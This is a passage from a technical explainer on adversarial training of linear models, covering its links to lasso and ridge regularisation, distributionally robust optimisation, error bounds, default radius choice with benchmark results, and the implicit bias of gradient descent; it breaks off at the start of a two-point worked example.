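Above the threshold $\bar\delta$, adversarial training can give solutions that ridge regression cannot, as an example with two training points shows. The inputs are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, with labels 1 and 2, under an $\ell_2$ attack. The minimum-norm interpolator is $(1,2,0)$, $\hat\alpha$ is about $(0.45,\,0.89)$, and $\bar\delta$ is about 0.56. Fitting the label 2 adds more to the norm, and it is the first label that the model stops fitting exactly. The weights are about $(1,\,1.85,\,0)$ at $\delta=0.6$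 and about $(1,\,1.50,\,0)$ at $\delta=0.7$, so the model still fits the label 1 exactly. Ridge regression shrinks both weights in the same proportion, so all its solutions are multiples of $(1,2,0)$ and no value of $\lambda$ produces $(1,\,1.85,\,0)$.

In their 2022 version, Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a simpler but generally incorrect condition for interpolation, that the radius be below the smallest non-zero entry of $X$. If both examples above have the label 1, this condition allows $\delta=0.8$. At that radius the interpolator $(1,1,0)$ has an adversarial loss of 1.28, whereas setting all the weights to zero gives a loss of 1. The exact threshold for these data is 0.71.

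A simulation by Ribeiro and colleagues shows the transition on larger data. They drew 60 examples with 200 independent Gaussian features, made the labels a linear function of the features plus noise, and repeated the experiment five times. The training error of ridge regression and the lasso declined gradually as $\lambda$ fell, whereas that of adversarial training dropped abruptly to zero, up to numerical precision, at the computed $\bar\delta$. They saw the same drop in four other settings, including predicting a trait of wheat plants from their genomes.

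In all five simulated settings, the threshold $\bar\delta$ grew relative to the typical size of an input as the number of features increased. More features give the model more ways to fit a label with small weights, so the entries of $\hat\alpha$ shrink. In one setting, where the inputs came from random cosine functions, $\bar\delta$ fell in absolute terms, but the inputs shrank faster.

One might hope that a high threshold makes the interpolator robust on fresh inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues proved a bound of this kind. The root-mean-square error under attack at a test radius $\delta_{\text{test}}$ exceeds the root-mean-square clean error by at most

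$$\frac{\delta_{\text{test}}}{\bar\delta}\sqrt{R^{\text{adv}}(\hat\beta;\bar\delta)},$$

where $R^{\text{adv}}(\hat\beta;\bar\delta)$ is the adversarial training loss at the threshold. For an interpolator that loss is $\bar\delta^2\|\hat\beta\|_*^2$, so $\bar\delta$ cancels and the bound is simply $\delta_{\text{test}}\|\hat\beta\|_*$. The threshold does carry some information, because they also show that $\|\hat\beta\|_*$ is at most the mean absolute label divided by $\bar\delta$. A high threshold therefore guarantees small weights relative to the labels. The guarantee is much weaker if the norms do not match. When an $\ell_\infty$ attack hits the minimum-$\ell_2$-norm interpolator, the bound grows by a factor of $\sqrt p$, which is about 14 for 200 features.

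### Large radii: the zero solution

Whatever the number of features, the zero vector minimises the adversarial loss if and only if

$$\delta\ \ge\ \frac{\|X^\top y\|}{\|y\|_1},$$

where the norm in the numerator is the one that measures the attack. The vector $m=X^\top y/\|y\|_1$ is a weighted average of the inputs, with each input multiplied by the sign of its label and weighted by the label's size. If the attack can reach as far as $m$, it can subtract $m$ from every input with a positive label and add it to every input with a negative one. After that, $X^\top y$ is zero and least squares has nothing left to fit, so no weights do better than zero. Below this radius, a small step in the right direction lowers the loss.

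The lasso has a similar cut-off, at $\lambda=2\|X^\top y\|_\infty/n$, and ridge regression has none. With a single unit-length input and label 1, both thresholds of adversarial training equal 1, which is why the solution jumps. For the two examples with labels 1 and 2, the upper threshold is about 0.75, so between 0.56 and 0.75 the solution is nonzero but does not interpolate the data. If both labels are 1, the thresholds are again equal, at 0.71.

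### In between: the lasso and ridge paths

A method's regularisation path is the curve its solution follows as $\lambda$ or $\delta$ varies. Adversarial training can follow the path of the lasso or ridge regression if the cross term stops depending on the fit. Ribeiro and colleagues give three conditions for this: the labels must be non-negative, every feature must have mean zero over the training set, and the weights must satisfy $\|\hat\beta\|_*\le\min_i |y_i|/\|x_i\|$.

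The bound on the weights ensures that no prediction exceeds its label in size, so no residual is negative and the mean absolute residual is just the mean residual. Because the features have mean zero, the predictions also average to zero, and the mean residual equals the mean label $\bar y$ whatever the weights are. The adversarial loss becomes

$$\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2+2\delta\bar y\,\|\beta\|_*+\delta^2\|\beta\|_*^2,$$

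in which the penalty depends only on $\|\beta\|_*$ and constants. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack the solution therefore lies on the lasso path, and under an $\ell_2$ attack it lies on the ridge path.

Setting the slopes of the penalties equal gives the matching values of $\lambda$, which are $\lambda=2\delta(\bar y+\delta\|\hat\beta\|_1)$ for the lasso and $\lambda=\delta^2+\delta\bar y/\|\hat\beta\|_2$ for ridge regression. Both depend on $\hat\beta$, so one has to solve the adversarial problem to find the equivalent penalty. The ridge formula also shows how adversarial training can shrink the weights to zero at a finite radius. As the weights approach zero, the second term grows without limit, and so does $\lambda$.

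These conditions assume a model with no constant term, which cannot fit the average label, so that average stays in the residuals. Subtracting the mean from the labels first, as is common practice, makes some labels negative, and the result no longer applies. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that an approximate version holds for large samples if the distribution of the inputs is symmetric around zero, with the mean label replaced by $\frac1n\sum_i s_iy_i$, where $s_i$ is the sign of the $i$-th residual. But this requires the signs of the residuals to be nearly unrelated to the inputs. That is plausible when the residuals are mostly noise, but much less so at a large radius, where the shrunken model leaves part of the signal in its residuals.

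Their example with real data uses the Diabetes dataset, which has 442 patients and 10 variables: age, sex, body mass index, average blood pressure and six blood measurements. The label measures how far the disease has progressed a year later and is positive for every patient. When they plotted the coefficients against $\|\hat\beta\|_1$, the paths of the lasso and $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training were almost indistinguishable, and both methods set some coefficients to exactly zero. The similarity continued well outside the range where the conditions hold. Ridge regression and $\ell_2$ adversarial training also gave similar paths, except at large radii, where the ridge coefficients decayed slowly but the adversarially trained ones all dropped to zero at a radius of about 0.3.

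The comparison is made by eye, on a dataset favourable to the result, with positive labels and far more patients than variables. Plotting against the norm also does not show that the two methods reach the same coefficients at different parameter values. Still, for data of this kind, the lasso and $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training can produce nearly the same models.

### How the shape of the disturbance fixes the penalty

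Adversarial training caps the perturbation to each row of $X$ separately. Other caps lead to other penalties, many of them exact. In the table, $r$ is the vector of residuals, RMS is the root-mean-square residual, and $\delta$ is the size of the cap in each case.

| What the cap limits | Loss | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| The perturbation of each example | Mean squared error | Mean of $(\lvert r_i\rvert+\delta\lVert\beta\rVert_*)^2$ |
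| The $\ell_2$ length of each feature's column of changes | $\lVert r\rVert_2$ | $\lVert r\rVert_2+\delta\lVert\beta\rVert_1$ |
| The root of the sum of all squared changes | $\lVert r\rVert_2$ | $\lVert r\rVert_2+\delta\lVert\beta\rVert_2$ |
| The sum of the perturbation sizes over all examples | Total hinge loss, classes not separable | Total hinge loss $+\,\delta\lVert\beta\rVert_*$ |
| The root-mean-square distance that the data move | Mean squared error | $(\text{RMS}+\delta\lVert\beta\rVert_*)^2$ |
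| The mean distance that the data move | Mean logistic or hinge loss | Mean loss $+\,\delta\lVert\beta\rVert_*$ |

The row for columns is the square-root lasso, which Xu and colleagues prove as follows. If the perturbation changes column $j$ by a vector $\zeta_j$, the residual vector changes by $-\sum_j\beta_j\zeta_j$. By the triangle inequality, the length of this change is at most $\delta\sum_j|\beta_j|$. The attack reaches this bound by pointing every $\zeta_j$ along the residual vector, with the sign opposite to that of $\beta_j$. The worst-case residual length is therefore the original length plus $\delta\|\beta\|_1$. Dividing by $\sqrt n$ gives the root-mean-square residual plus $(\delta/\sqrt n)\|\beta\|_1$, the usual form of the square-root lasso. Statisticians like this method because they can choose the penalty strength without knowing how noisy the labels are, and $\ell_\infty$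 adversarial training has the same property.

Xu and colleagues also let the cap $c_j$ differ between columns, which gives the weighted penalty $\sum_j c_j|\beta_j|$. A feature measured less accurately then receives a heavier penalty. More generally, capping a norm of the list of column lengths gives a penalty equal to the dual norm of the weights. Capping the $\ell_2$ norm of the list gives an $\ell_2$ penalty, the case El Ghaoui and Lebret studied. Every norm penalty on the weights therefore corresponds to some set of disturbances, so choosing a penalty amounts to guessing how the data might be wrong.

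For classification, the support vector machine minimises the hinge loss $\max(1-m,\,0)$ of the margin $m$ plus a norm penalty. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* that adversarial training gives exactly this penalty if the sizes of the perturbations sum to at most $\delta$ across all examples and no linear classifier gets every training example right. Lowering an example's margin raises its hinge loss by at most the same amount, so the perturbations can raise the total loss by at most $\delta\|\beta\|_*$. Every candidate classifier gets at least one example wrong, and on that example the loss rises by exactly as much as the margin falls, so a perturbation of size $\delta$ there can reach the bound.

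If the classes are separable, the penalty may overstate how much the attack increases the loss. For instance, with weights of norm 1 and a budget of 1, the attack can lower a margin of 3 only to 2, where the hinge loss is still zero, but the penalty adds 1.

Capping each example's perturbation separately gives the adversarial training objective, $\sum_i\max(1-m_i+\delta\|\beta\|_*,\,0)$. The effective penalty on $\|\beta\|_*$ is $\delta$ times the number of examples whose attacked margin is below 1, which changes with the weights. Xu and colleagues regard separate caps as too conservative for ordinary noise, because they allow every example to suffer its worst case at once. To cover every perturbation that a shared budget of $\delta$ allows, each separate cap must be $\delta$, which allows $n$ times as much total perturbation. They think this explains an earlier finding that the ordinary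 support vector machine often outperforms classifiers trained against separate caps when the disturbances are neutral noise. The objection no longer applies if an attacker can alter every input.

### Moving a distribution instead of individual examples

The last two rows of the table come from Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation. This method treats the training set as a distribution with mass $1/n$ on each example and minimises the worst expected loss over all distributions within a given transport distance of it. The transport distance between two distributions measures how much mass must move, and how far, to turn one into the other. Unlike an ordinary perturbation, transport can split an example and move only part of its mass.

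For squared loss, *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (Blanchet, Kang and Murthy, 2016) caps the mean squared distance and allows only the inputs to move. With a cap of $\delta^2$, the worst-case mean squared error is exactly $(\text{RMS}+\delta\|\beta\|_*)^2$, where RMS is the root-mean-square residual. The result is the same when individual perturbations share a root-mean-square budget of $\delta$. For an $\ell_\infty$ distance, the minimiser is again the square-root lasso. If the labels can move too, the penalty applies to the longer vector $(-\beta,1)$. With Euclidean distances, this gives El Ghaoui and Lebret's term, $\sqrt{\|\beta\|_2^2+1}$.

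For logistic and hinge loss, Blanchet and colleagues capped the mean distance itself. The worst case is then the ordinary mean loss plus $\delta\|\beta\|_*$, whether or not the classes are separable. Separability doesn't matter because the mass can be split, with a small share moved a long way. In the earlier example, with margin 3, weights of norm 1 and a budget of 1, moving 1% of the mass a distance of 100 lowers the margin there to $-97$. The hinge loss there is then 98, which adds 0.98 to the expected loss. Moving 0.1% of the mass a distance of 1,000 adds 0.998. The increase approaches the full penalty of 1 as the share shrinks and the distance grows.

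The same is true of logistic loss, so the penalty in this problem cannot fade as the model grows confident. In adversarial training the penalty can fade, because the cap limits how far each example can move, and an example with a large enough margin cannot be moved close to the decision boundary. The cap on the mean distance in this problem allows for a few grossly corrupted records, while the cap on each example in adversarial training describes an attacker who can change every input slightly.

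### How far apart the two problems can be

Adversarial training with squared loss has no exact penalty of this kind, but Bertsimas and Copenhaver showed how closely a fixed penalty can bracket it. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the worst-case length of the residual vector lies between

$$\|r\|_2+\delta\|\beta\|_1\qquad\text{and}\qquad \|r\|_2+\sqrt n\,\delta\|\beta\|_1.$$

The upper bound is exact if all residuals have the same size, and the lower bound is exact in the limit where one example accounts for nearly all the error. Neither bound can therefore be improved without further assumptions. For the 442 patients in the Diabetes data, the two penalties differ by a factor of 21, so the radius alone is a poor guide to the strength of the equivalent penalty.

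The size of the residuals relative to one another determines where in this range a problem falls. At small radii the penalty is approximately

$$\sqrt n\,\delta\|\beta\|_1\cdot\frac{\text{mean absolute residual}}{\text{root-mean-square residual}}.$$

If the residuals are normally distributed, the ratio is about 0.80 whatever their scale. Adversarial training then behaves much like a square-root lasso with a penalty about 20% weaker than the upper bound, and their solutions stay close as long as the residuals stay roughly normal along the path. The ratio falls when a few examples are much harder to fit than the rest. It also changes when the model starts to fit some labels exactly and not others, as it did with the labels 1 and 2, and the solutions then leave the path of any fixed penalty.

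## How do the data set the strength of the penalty, and what test error follows?

For an $\ell_2$ attack, adversarial least squares has the same solution as a ridge regression in which each example's squared residual has its own weight. The residuals determine both the weights and the penalty strength, so these aren't known before solving the problem, but one can find them by solving a sequence of ridge regressions.

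### A sequence of ridge regressions

The derivation rests on an identity that optimisation researchers call the η-trick. For two positive numbers $u$ and $v$,

$$(u+v)^2=\min_{0<\eta<1}\left[\frac{u^2}{\eta}+\frac{v^2}{1-\eta}\right],$$

and the minimum is at $\eta=u/(u+v)$. Substituting this value gives $u(u+v)+v(u+v)$, which is the left-hand side. The identity replaces the square of a sum with a sum of squares, and so removes the cross term, at the cost of one extra variable.

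In the adversarial loss, $u$ is the absolute residual $|r_i|$ and $v$ is the shift $\delta\|\beta\|_2$, so each example has its own

$$\eta_i=\frac{|r_i|}{|r_i|+\delta\|\beta\|_2}.$$

If we hold the $\eta_i$ fixed, what remains is a ridge problem in $\beta$:

$$\frac1n\sum_i w_i\,(y_i-x_i^\top\beta)^2+\lambda\|\beta\|_2^2.$$

The multiplier $w_i$ is $1/\eta_i$, and $\lambda$ is the average of $\delta^2/(1-\eta_i)$. Written out, these are

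$$w_i=1+\frac{\delta\|\beta\|_2}{|r_i|},\qquad \lambda=\delta^2+\delta\cdot\frac{\text{mean absolute residual}}{\|\beta\|_2}.$$

Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, turned this into an algorithm. It starts with every multiplier equal to 1, solves the ridge problem, recomputes the multipliers and the penalty from the new residuals, and repeats. The objective is convex in $\beta$ and the $\eta_i$ together, so the alternation converges to the adversarial training solution, given a tiny constant in the formulas to prevent division by zero. (Anyone implementing this should check the printed formulas. Ribeiro and colleagues printed $\eta_i$ upside down in their 2025 paper on kernels, which would make it larger than 1, and the update rules in the 2024 paper leave out factors of $\delta$.)

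In the running example, $\beta=(3,-4)$, $\delta=0.1$, and the two residuals are 2 and 0.1. Their squares are multiplied by 1.25 and 6, and the weighted squares average 2.53. The penalty strength is $0.01+0.1\times1.05/5=0.031$, so the penalty adds $0.031\times25=0.775$. The total is 3.305, which is the average of the two attacked losses, 6.25 and 0.36.

The example with the smaller residual gets the larger multiplier, even though the attack does more damage to the other one, because multiplying $r_i^2$ by $\delta\|\beta\|_2/|r_i|$ gives $\delta\|\beta\|_2|r_i|$, the absolute-error part of the cross term. Absolute error pulls a residual towards zero equally strongly however small it is, while the pull of squared error weakens as the residual shrinks. As a residual approaches zero, its multiplier grows without limit, which is how adversarial training can fit one label exactly while missing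 another, as it did with the labels 1 and 2 in the previous section. Ordinary ridge regression can't do this because it gives every example the same multiplier.

For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the same trick splits $\delta\|\beta\|_1$ into one term per feature, and each feature gets its own ridge penalty. The penalty on $\beta_j^2$ is

$$\frac{\delta\,(\text{mean absolute residual}+\delta\|\beta\|_1)}{|\beta_j|}.$$

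A small weight therefore gets a large penalty, which makes it smaller still in the next round, and the useless weights shrink towards zero.

### The effective ridge parameter for Gaussian data

Because of the multipliers, we cannot tell from $\lambda$ alone whether any ordinary ridge regression would give the same weights, or which one. For Gaussian data with unlimited examples, one does, and we can calculate its penalty strength.

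Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, and each label is a linear function of the input plus Gaussian noise. The residual is then also Gaussian, with some standard deviation $s$, and its mean absolute value is $cs$, where $c=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, showed that the expected attacked loss on fresh data has the same closed form as the training loss, with an expectation in place of the average. Here it equals

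$$s^2+2c\delta s\|\beta\|_2+\delta^2\|\beta\|_2^2.$$

Both $s$ and $\|\beta\|_2$ depend on the weights. Write $a=s/\|\beta\|_2$ for the size of the residuals relative to the weights. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so

$$\Bigl(1+\frac{c\delta}{a}\Bigr)\nabla s^2+2\,(\delta^2+c\delta a)\,\beta=0.$$

Ordinary ridge regression with strength $\lambda$ has the condition $\nabla s^2+2\lambda\beta=0$. Dividing the adversarial condition by its first bracket gives the effective ridge parameter:

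$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\delta a\,(\delta+ca)}{a+c\delta}.$$

At a radius of 0.1, $\lambda_{\text{eff}}$ is about 0.24 when $a=3$, 0.083 when $a=1$, and exactly $\delta^2=0.01$ when $a=0.1$. When the residuals are large relative to the weights, it is close to $0.80\,\delta a$, so it rises in proportion to the residuals. As $a$ approaches zero, so does $\lambda_{\text{eff}}$, even though the $\lambda$ of the reweighted problem never falls below $\delta^2$, because the multipliers increase the importance of the data and so make the penalty relatively weaker.

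The formula contains $a$, which depends on the solution, so one has to solve for the two together. With independent features of variance 1, true weights of length 1 and $\delta=0.1$, the effective parameter is 0.091 when the label noise has standard deviation 1 and 0.32 when it has standard deviation 3. The penalty is about 3.5 times stronger in the second case, at the same radius, because the labels are noisier.

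Without noise, the true weights have zero residuals, and the solution equals them at every radius up to $c\approx0.80$. At a radius of $1/c\approx1.25$ or more, the solution's weights are all zero. These two radii are the unlimited-data counterparts of the thresholds in the previous section.

The derivation needs the input and the residual to be jointly Gaussian. This guarantees that the *sign* of the residual covaries with each feature in the same proportion as the residual itself, so the multipliers reduce to a single factor. For other data, the equivalent ridge problem may not exist, but the reweighted problem exists whenever no residual is zero.

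### The penalty during training

The same gradient shows how the penalty changes during training. On average, each step of gradient descent on the attacked loss is a step of ridge regression with penalty $\lambda_{\text{eff}}$ and a learning rate multiplied by $1+c\delta/a$. The penalty and the multiplier both change with $a$. A model that starts from small weights has a large $a$ at first and therefore a strong penalty, which weakens as the weights grow and the fit improves.

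Sabelli found an adaptive learning rate and an adaptive ridge penalty of this kind for stochastic gradient descent, where the randomness of the steps also matters. The ratio that governs Sabelli's equations is $1/a$ in the notation used here. If this ratio converges, its limit solves a fixed-point equation, and the final weights solve a ridge regression whose penalty is the limit of the adaptive penalty. As the learning rate tends to zero, the result agrees with earlier work on the exact minimiser.

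Without label noise, a small enough constant learning rate brings ordinary least squares steadily closer to its solution. Sabelli also found that no constant learning rate guarantees this for the adversarial version. This is probably because the factor $1+c\delta/a$ makes the effective learning rate grow without limit as the residuals vanish, so any constant learning rate eventually produces steps that are too large.

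### Setting the radius without knowing the noise

The right penalty strength for the lasso depends on how noisy the labels are, which we rarely know in advance. $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training avoids this problem because its penalty grows with the noise. Ribeiro and colleagues showed this in 2023 by proving an error bound that can be compared with the standard bound for the lasso.

Suppose $y=X\beta^*+\varepsilon$, where $\beta^*$ is the true weight vector and $\varepsilon$ is the noise. The bounds are on the in-sample error $\frac1n\|X(\hat\beta-\beta^*)\|_2^2$, which is the average squared difference between the model's predictions and the noise-free labels at the training inputs.

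| Method | Condition | Bound on the in-sample error |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | $\lambda>\dfrac{3\lVert X^\top\varepsilon\rVert_\infty}{n}$ | $8\lambda\lVert\beta^*\rVert_1$ |
| $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training | $\delta>\dfrac{3\lVert X^\top\varepsilon\rVert_\infty}{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert_1}$ | $8\delta\lVert\beta^*\rVert_1\Bigl(\dfrac{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert_1}{n}+10\delta\lVert\beta^*\rVert_1\Bigr)$ |

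Both conditions require the penalty to outweigh the chance correlation between the noise and any one feature. Otherwise the model would use that feature to fit noise. If we set $\lambda=\delta\|\varepsilon\|_1/n$, the radius times the mean absolute noise, the two conditions become identical. The adversarial bound is then the lasso bound plus $80\delta^2\|\beta^*\|_1^2$. This extra term shrinks faster than the rest of the bound as $\delta$ falls.

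If the noise doubles, $\|X^\top\varepsilon\|_\infty$ doubles, so the lasso's $\lambda$ must double too. The condition on $\delta$ does not change, because its numerator and denominator both double. The cross term causes this cancellation, because the mean absolute residual in it estimates the noise level.

The required radius depends on the ratio of the largest entry of $X^\top\varepsilon/n$ to the mean absolute noise. For Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and inputs with no entry larger than $M$, the largest entry is a maximum over $p$ Gaussian variables, each with standard deviation at most $M\sigma/\sqrt n$, so it is at most about $M\sigma\sqrt{2\log p/n}$. The mean absolute noise is about $0.80\,\sigma$, so $\sigma$ cancels and the radius is proportional to $M\sqrt{\log p/n}$. With this radius, the error is of order $M\sigma\sqrt{\log p/n}$, the same as for a lasso tuned with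 knowledge of $\sigma$. Ribeiro and colleagues also proved a version of the bound for kernel methods in 2025.

Ribeiro and colleagues showed by contradiction that, for large $n$, this radius exceeds the interpolation threshold $\bar\delta$. If it did not, adversarial training would return the minimum-norm interpolator, and the bound would apply to it. But an interpolator reproduces the noise in every label, so its in-sample error stays near $\sigma^2$ as $n$ grows, while the bound falls towards zero. The error guarantee therefore applies to models that leave some training error, not to the interpolators that smaller radii produce.

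### Sparse weights and faster rates

With an error of order $\sqrt{\log p/n}$, one needs four times as many examples to halve the bound. For the lasso nobody can improve on this rate without further assumptions. Xie and Huo (2024), in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*, assumed that only $s$ of the $p$ true weights are non-zero, and that the inputs satisfy the restricted eigenvalue condition. This condition says, roughly, that a change to the weights concentrated on a few features must change the predictions noticeably, which rules out near-duplicate features. They proved that the error of $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training is then of order

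$$\frac{s\log p}{n},$$

so four times as many examples cut the bound to a quarter. Up to a logarithmic factor, no method can do better over all problems of this kind. The lasso and the square-root lasso were already known to reach this rate, and Xie and Huo were the first to prove it for adversarial training. Their radius is again a constant times $\sqrt{\log p/n}$ and does not involve $\sigma$.

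Unlike the lasso's bound, theirs does not fall to zero when the noise does, because it is proportional to the larger of a noise term and $164\|\beta^*\|_2^2$. I expect this is slack in the proof, since the Gaussian calculation above gave exact recovery without noise. Repeating that calculation for an $\ell_\infty$ attack on independent features gives exact recovery whenever $\delta\le0.80/\sqrt s$, which eventually holds as the radius shrinks.

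Xie and Huo also studied a version in which the attack perturbs features in groups, such as genes in the same pathway. Its bound is better when the non-zero weights are concentrated in a few groups.

The choice of norm matters when features far outnumber examples. In *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training*, Xing, Song and Cheng (2020) found that $\ell_2$ adversarial training interpolates the data and generalises poorly as the ratio of features to examples, $p/n$, grows. They added a lasso penalty to the adversarial loss and proved that, under a sparsity assumption, the resulting estimator approaches the right answer.

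### The default radius on wheat genomes and other data

The constants in these theorems are too large to use directly. With 504 examples and 55,067 features, each with a mean square of 1, the condition in the 2023 theorem requires a radius of about 0.78. If the labels are roughly normal, the formula for the zero solution in the previous section shows that this radius sets every weight to zero unless some single feature has a correlation of at least 0.62 with the label. The bound still holds when every weight is zero, but the model is useless because it makes the same prediction for every input.

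Those dimensions come from the National Institute for Applied Botany's Diverse MAGIC wheat dataset, which has genome sequences for 504 lines of wheat. The task is to predict a measured trait of the plant from its genes. In their 2023 experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues drew random noise $\xi$ in place of the unknown $\varepsilon$ and set the radius to $0.5\,\|X^\top\xi\|_\infty/\|\xi\|_1$. The test error was comparable to that of a lasso with a penalty chosen by five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model and tests each candidate penalty on held-out data. However, they chose the factor 0.5 empirically, after finding the theorem's 3 too conservative, so the method still involved some tuning.

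With the methods at their best settings, found by grid search, the lasso and $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training did much better than the minimum-$\ell_1$-norm interpolator on 1,000 genetic features. The three became similar in performance as the number of features grew. This fits the threshold result, since more features make interpolation possible with smaller weights, and fitting the noise exactly does less harm.

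In 2024, Ribeiro and colleagues replaced the hand-picked factor with a rule. The default radius is the 95th percentile of $\|X^\top\xi\|_\infty/\|\xi\|_1$ over random draws of $\xi$. If the labels were pure noise, this radius would give a model with all weights zero 95% of the time. It is a third of the radius the theorem requires, so the theorem does not strictly cover it. On all 55,067 wheat features, the model trained with the default radius explained 35% of the variance in the trait (interquartile range 27–46%), against 38% for the cross-validated lasso (27–41%). These ranges overlap too much to show which method is better. The ridge-based solver took less than five minutes, while a general-purpose convex solver had not converged after a day.

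They ran the same comparison on seven smaller datasets, then attacked the test inputs with a radius of 0.2. The table gives $R^2$, the share of variance the model explains. A negative value means the model does worse than always predicting the mean.

| Dataset | Training and test examples | Clean: lasso | Clean: adversarial | Attacked: lasso | Attacked: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution | 60 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
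| Diabetes | 442 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| US crime | 1,994 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Abalone | 4,177 | 0.52 | 0.49 | −0.37 | 0.18 |
| Wine | 4,898 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| House sales | 21,613 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Diamonds | 54,000 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

On clean data, adversarial training with the default radius never performs better than the cross-validated lasso, but it comes within 0.05 of it on every dataset without a search over penalties. Under attack, it outperforms the lasso on every dataset.

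That gain depends partly on the number of examples, because the default radius shrinks as $n$ grows. If the features have variance 1, the default is roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for the 60 cities in the pollution data, which is larger than the test attack of 0.2. For the diamonds it is only about 0.01, and the adversarially trained model loses nearly as much accuracy under attack as the lasso. Abalone is an exception, with a default radius of only about 0.05 but the largest gain in the table. This is probably because its features are overlapping measurements of the same shellfish. A lasso with a weak penalty can give such features large weights of opposite sign, which make it vulnerable to attack, and a little more shrinkage removes them with little loss of accuracy.

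### A radius that shrinks and a radius set by a threat

The good error rates in this section all depend on a radius that goes to zero as the data accumulate. Xie and Huo worked out how fast it should shrink under an $\ell_\infty$ attack when the number of features is fixed. The outcome depends on how the radius compares with $1/\sqrt n$, the scale of the sampling error in the weights:

- If the radius shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, its effect disappears, and the estimate has the same limiting distribution as one from ordinary training.
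- If it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, the bias from the penalty and the sampling error are of the same size. The exact zeros described earlier survive in the limit only at this rate.
- If it shrinks more slowly, the bias dominates. The estimate still approaches the truth, but only as fast as the radius shrinks.

Someone defending against an attacker cannot choose the radius this way. If the attacker can change each input by 0.1, collecting more data does not make the attacker weaker, so the radius has to stay at 0.1.

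In the Gaussian example, with noise of standard deviation 1, true weights of length 1 and $\delta=0.1$, the effective ridge parameter is 0.091 however many examples there are, so the trained weights stay about 8% too small. With ten features and a million examples, ordinary least squares has an expected excess error of about 0.00001 on clean inputs, whereas the shrinkage alone adds 0.007. Training with a radius of $1/\sqrt n$ would make the shrinkage negligible, but at a million examples that radius is 0.001, a hundredth of the attacker's radius.

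At an attack radius of 0.1, the shrunken weights have an expected attacked loss of 1.162, compared with 1.170 for the true weights, so the 8% is not a mistake for the defender. The two kinds of radius lead to different target weights. A proof that adversarial training converges to the true weights therefore applies to clean error and does not guarantee low loss under an attack of fixed size.

Even when the attack radius is known, training at that radius may not be best if data are limited. In their 2023 experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues found that a different training radius sometimes gave the lowest error under attack. With few examples, the penalty also has to keep the model from fitting noise, which may require a different amount of shrinkage than defending against the attack does.

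## Does the optimiser add a preference of its own?

In regression, the adversarial objective usually determines the weights regardless of the optimiser. Ordinary least squares with more features than examples has infinitely many solutions, and gradient descent from zero reaches the one with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack with a small positive radius, the minimiser is the interpolator with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm, so any algorithm that solves the problem reaches it.

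In classification, the objective does not always determine which solution the optimiser reaches. If the training data stay separable under attack, no finite weights minimise the logistic loss, so the weights keep growing and the predicted classes depend only on the weights' direction. Many directions bring the loss to zero, and different algorithms follow different ones. Researchers call an algorithm's tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others its implicit bias.

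### The robust max-margin direction

Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, worked out when the objective leaves this choice open. They used the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the margin, because it behaves like logistic loss at large margins. An attack multiplies every example's exponential loss by the same factor, $e^{\delta\|\beta\|_*}$. Taking the logarithm of the average loss does not move its minimum, and gives

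$$\log\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_i e^{-y_ix_i^\top\beta}\Bigr)+\delta\|\beta\|_*,$$

so for this loss the penalty separates completely from the data term.

Let $\delta_{\max}$ be the largest radius at which a linear classifier can classify every perturbed training example correctly. Li and colleagues proved that above $\delta_{\max}$ adversarial training has exactly one finite minimiser, and that ordinary training with some penalty $\lambda\|\beta\|_*$ has the same minimiser. Setting the gradients to zero shows that $\lambda$ is $\delta$ times the ordinary training loss at the solution, so the penalty's strength again depends on the data and the fit. Below $\delta_{\max}$, increasing the weights in a suitable direction lowers the first term faster than it raises the second, so there is no minimiser.

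In that case, they proved, gradient descent converges to the robust max-margin direction,

$$\arg\max_{\|\beta\|_2=1}\ \min_i\ \bigl(y_ix_i^\top\beta-\delta\|\beta\|_*\bigr).$$

This is the direction of the separator with the largest margin after every training point has moved in the worst allowed way. As the weights grow, the example with the smallest margin under attack accounts for nearly all of the loss, so training mostly raises that margin. The dual norm in the formula comes from the attack, while the $\ell_2$ norm comes from gradient descent, where step size is measured by Euclidean length.

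Under an $\ell_2$ attack the two norms are the same. Every candidate direction has length 1, so the attack subtracts the same $\delta$ from every margin and doesn't change which direction is best. For separable data, $\ell_2$ adversarial training therefore converges to the same linear classifier as ordinary training. It can converge much faster because the attack keeps the losses and gradients large, and the length of the weight vector grows roughly as $\log t/(\delta_{\max}-\delta)$ after $t$ steps. With a radius set close enough to $\delta_{\max}$ for a planned run of $T$ steps, Li and colleagues' bound on the error in direction falls roughly as $1/\sqrt T$, whereas the known rate for ordinary training is $1/\log T$.

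An $\ell_\infty$ attack does change the direction. The $\ell_1$ norm of a vector with unit $\ell_2$ norm is 1 if all the weight is on one feature and $\sqrt p$ if the weight is spread evenly over $p$ features, so the attack reduces the margin more for classifiers that spread their weight over many features.

### Two training points

*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) gives a small example solvable by hand. The training points are $(1/2,\,1/4)$ and $(1/2,\,1/2)$, both labelled $+1$, and the $\ell_\infty$ radius is $1/4$.

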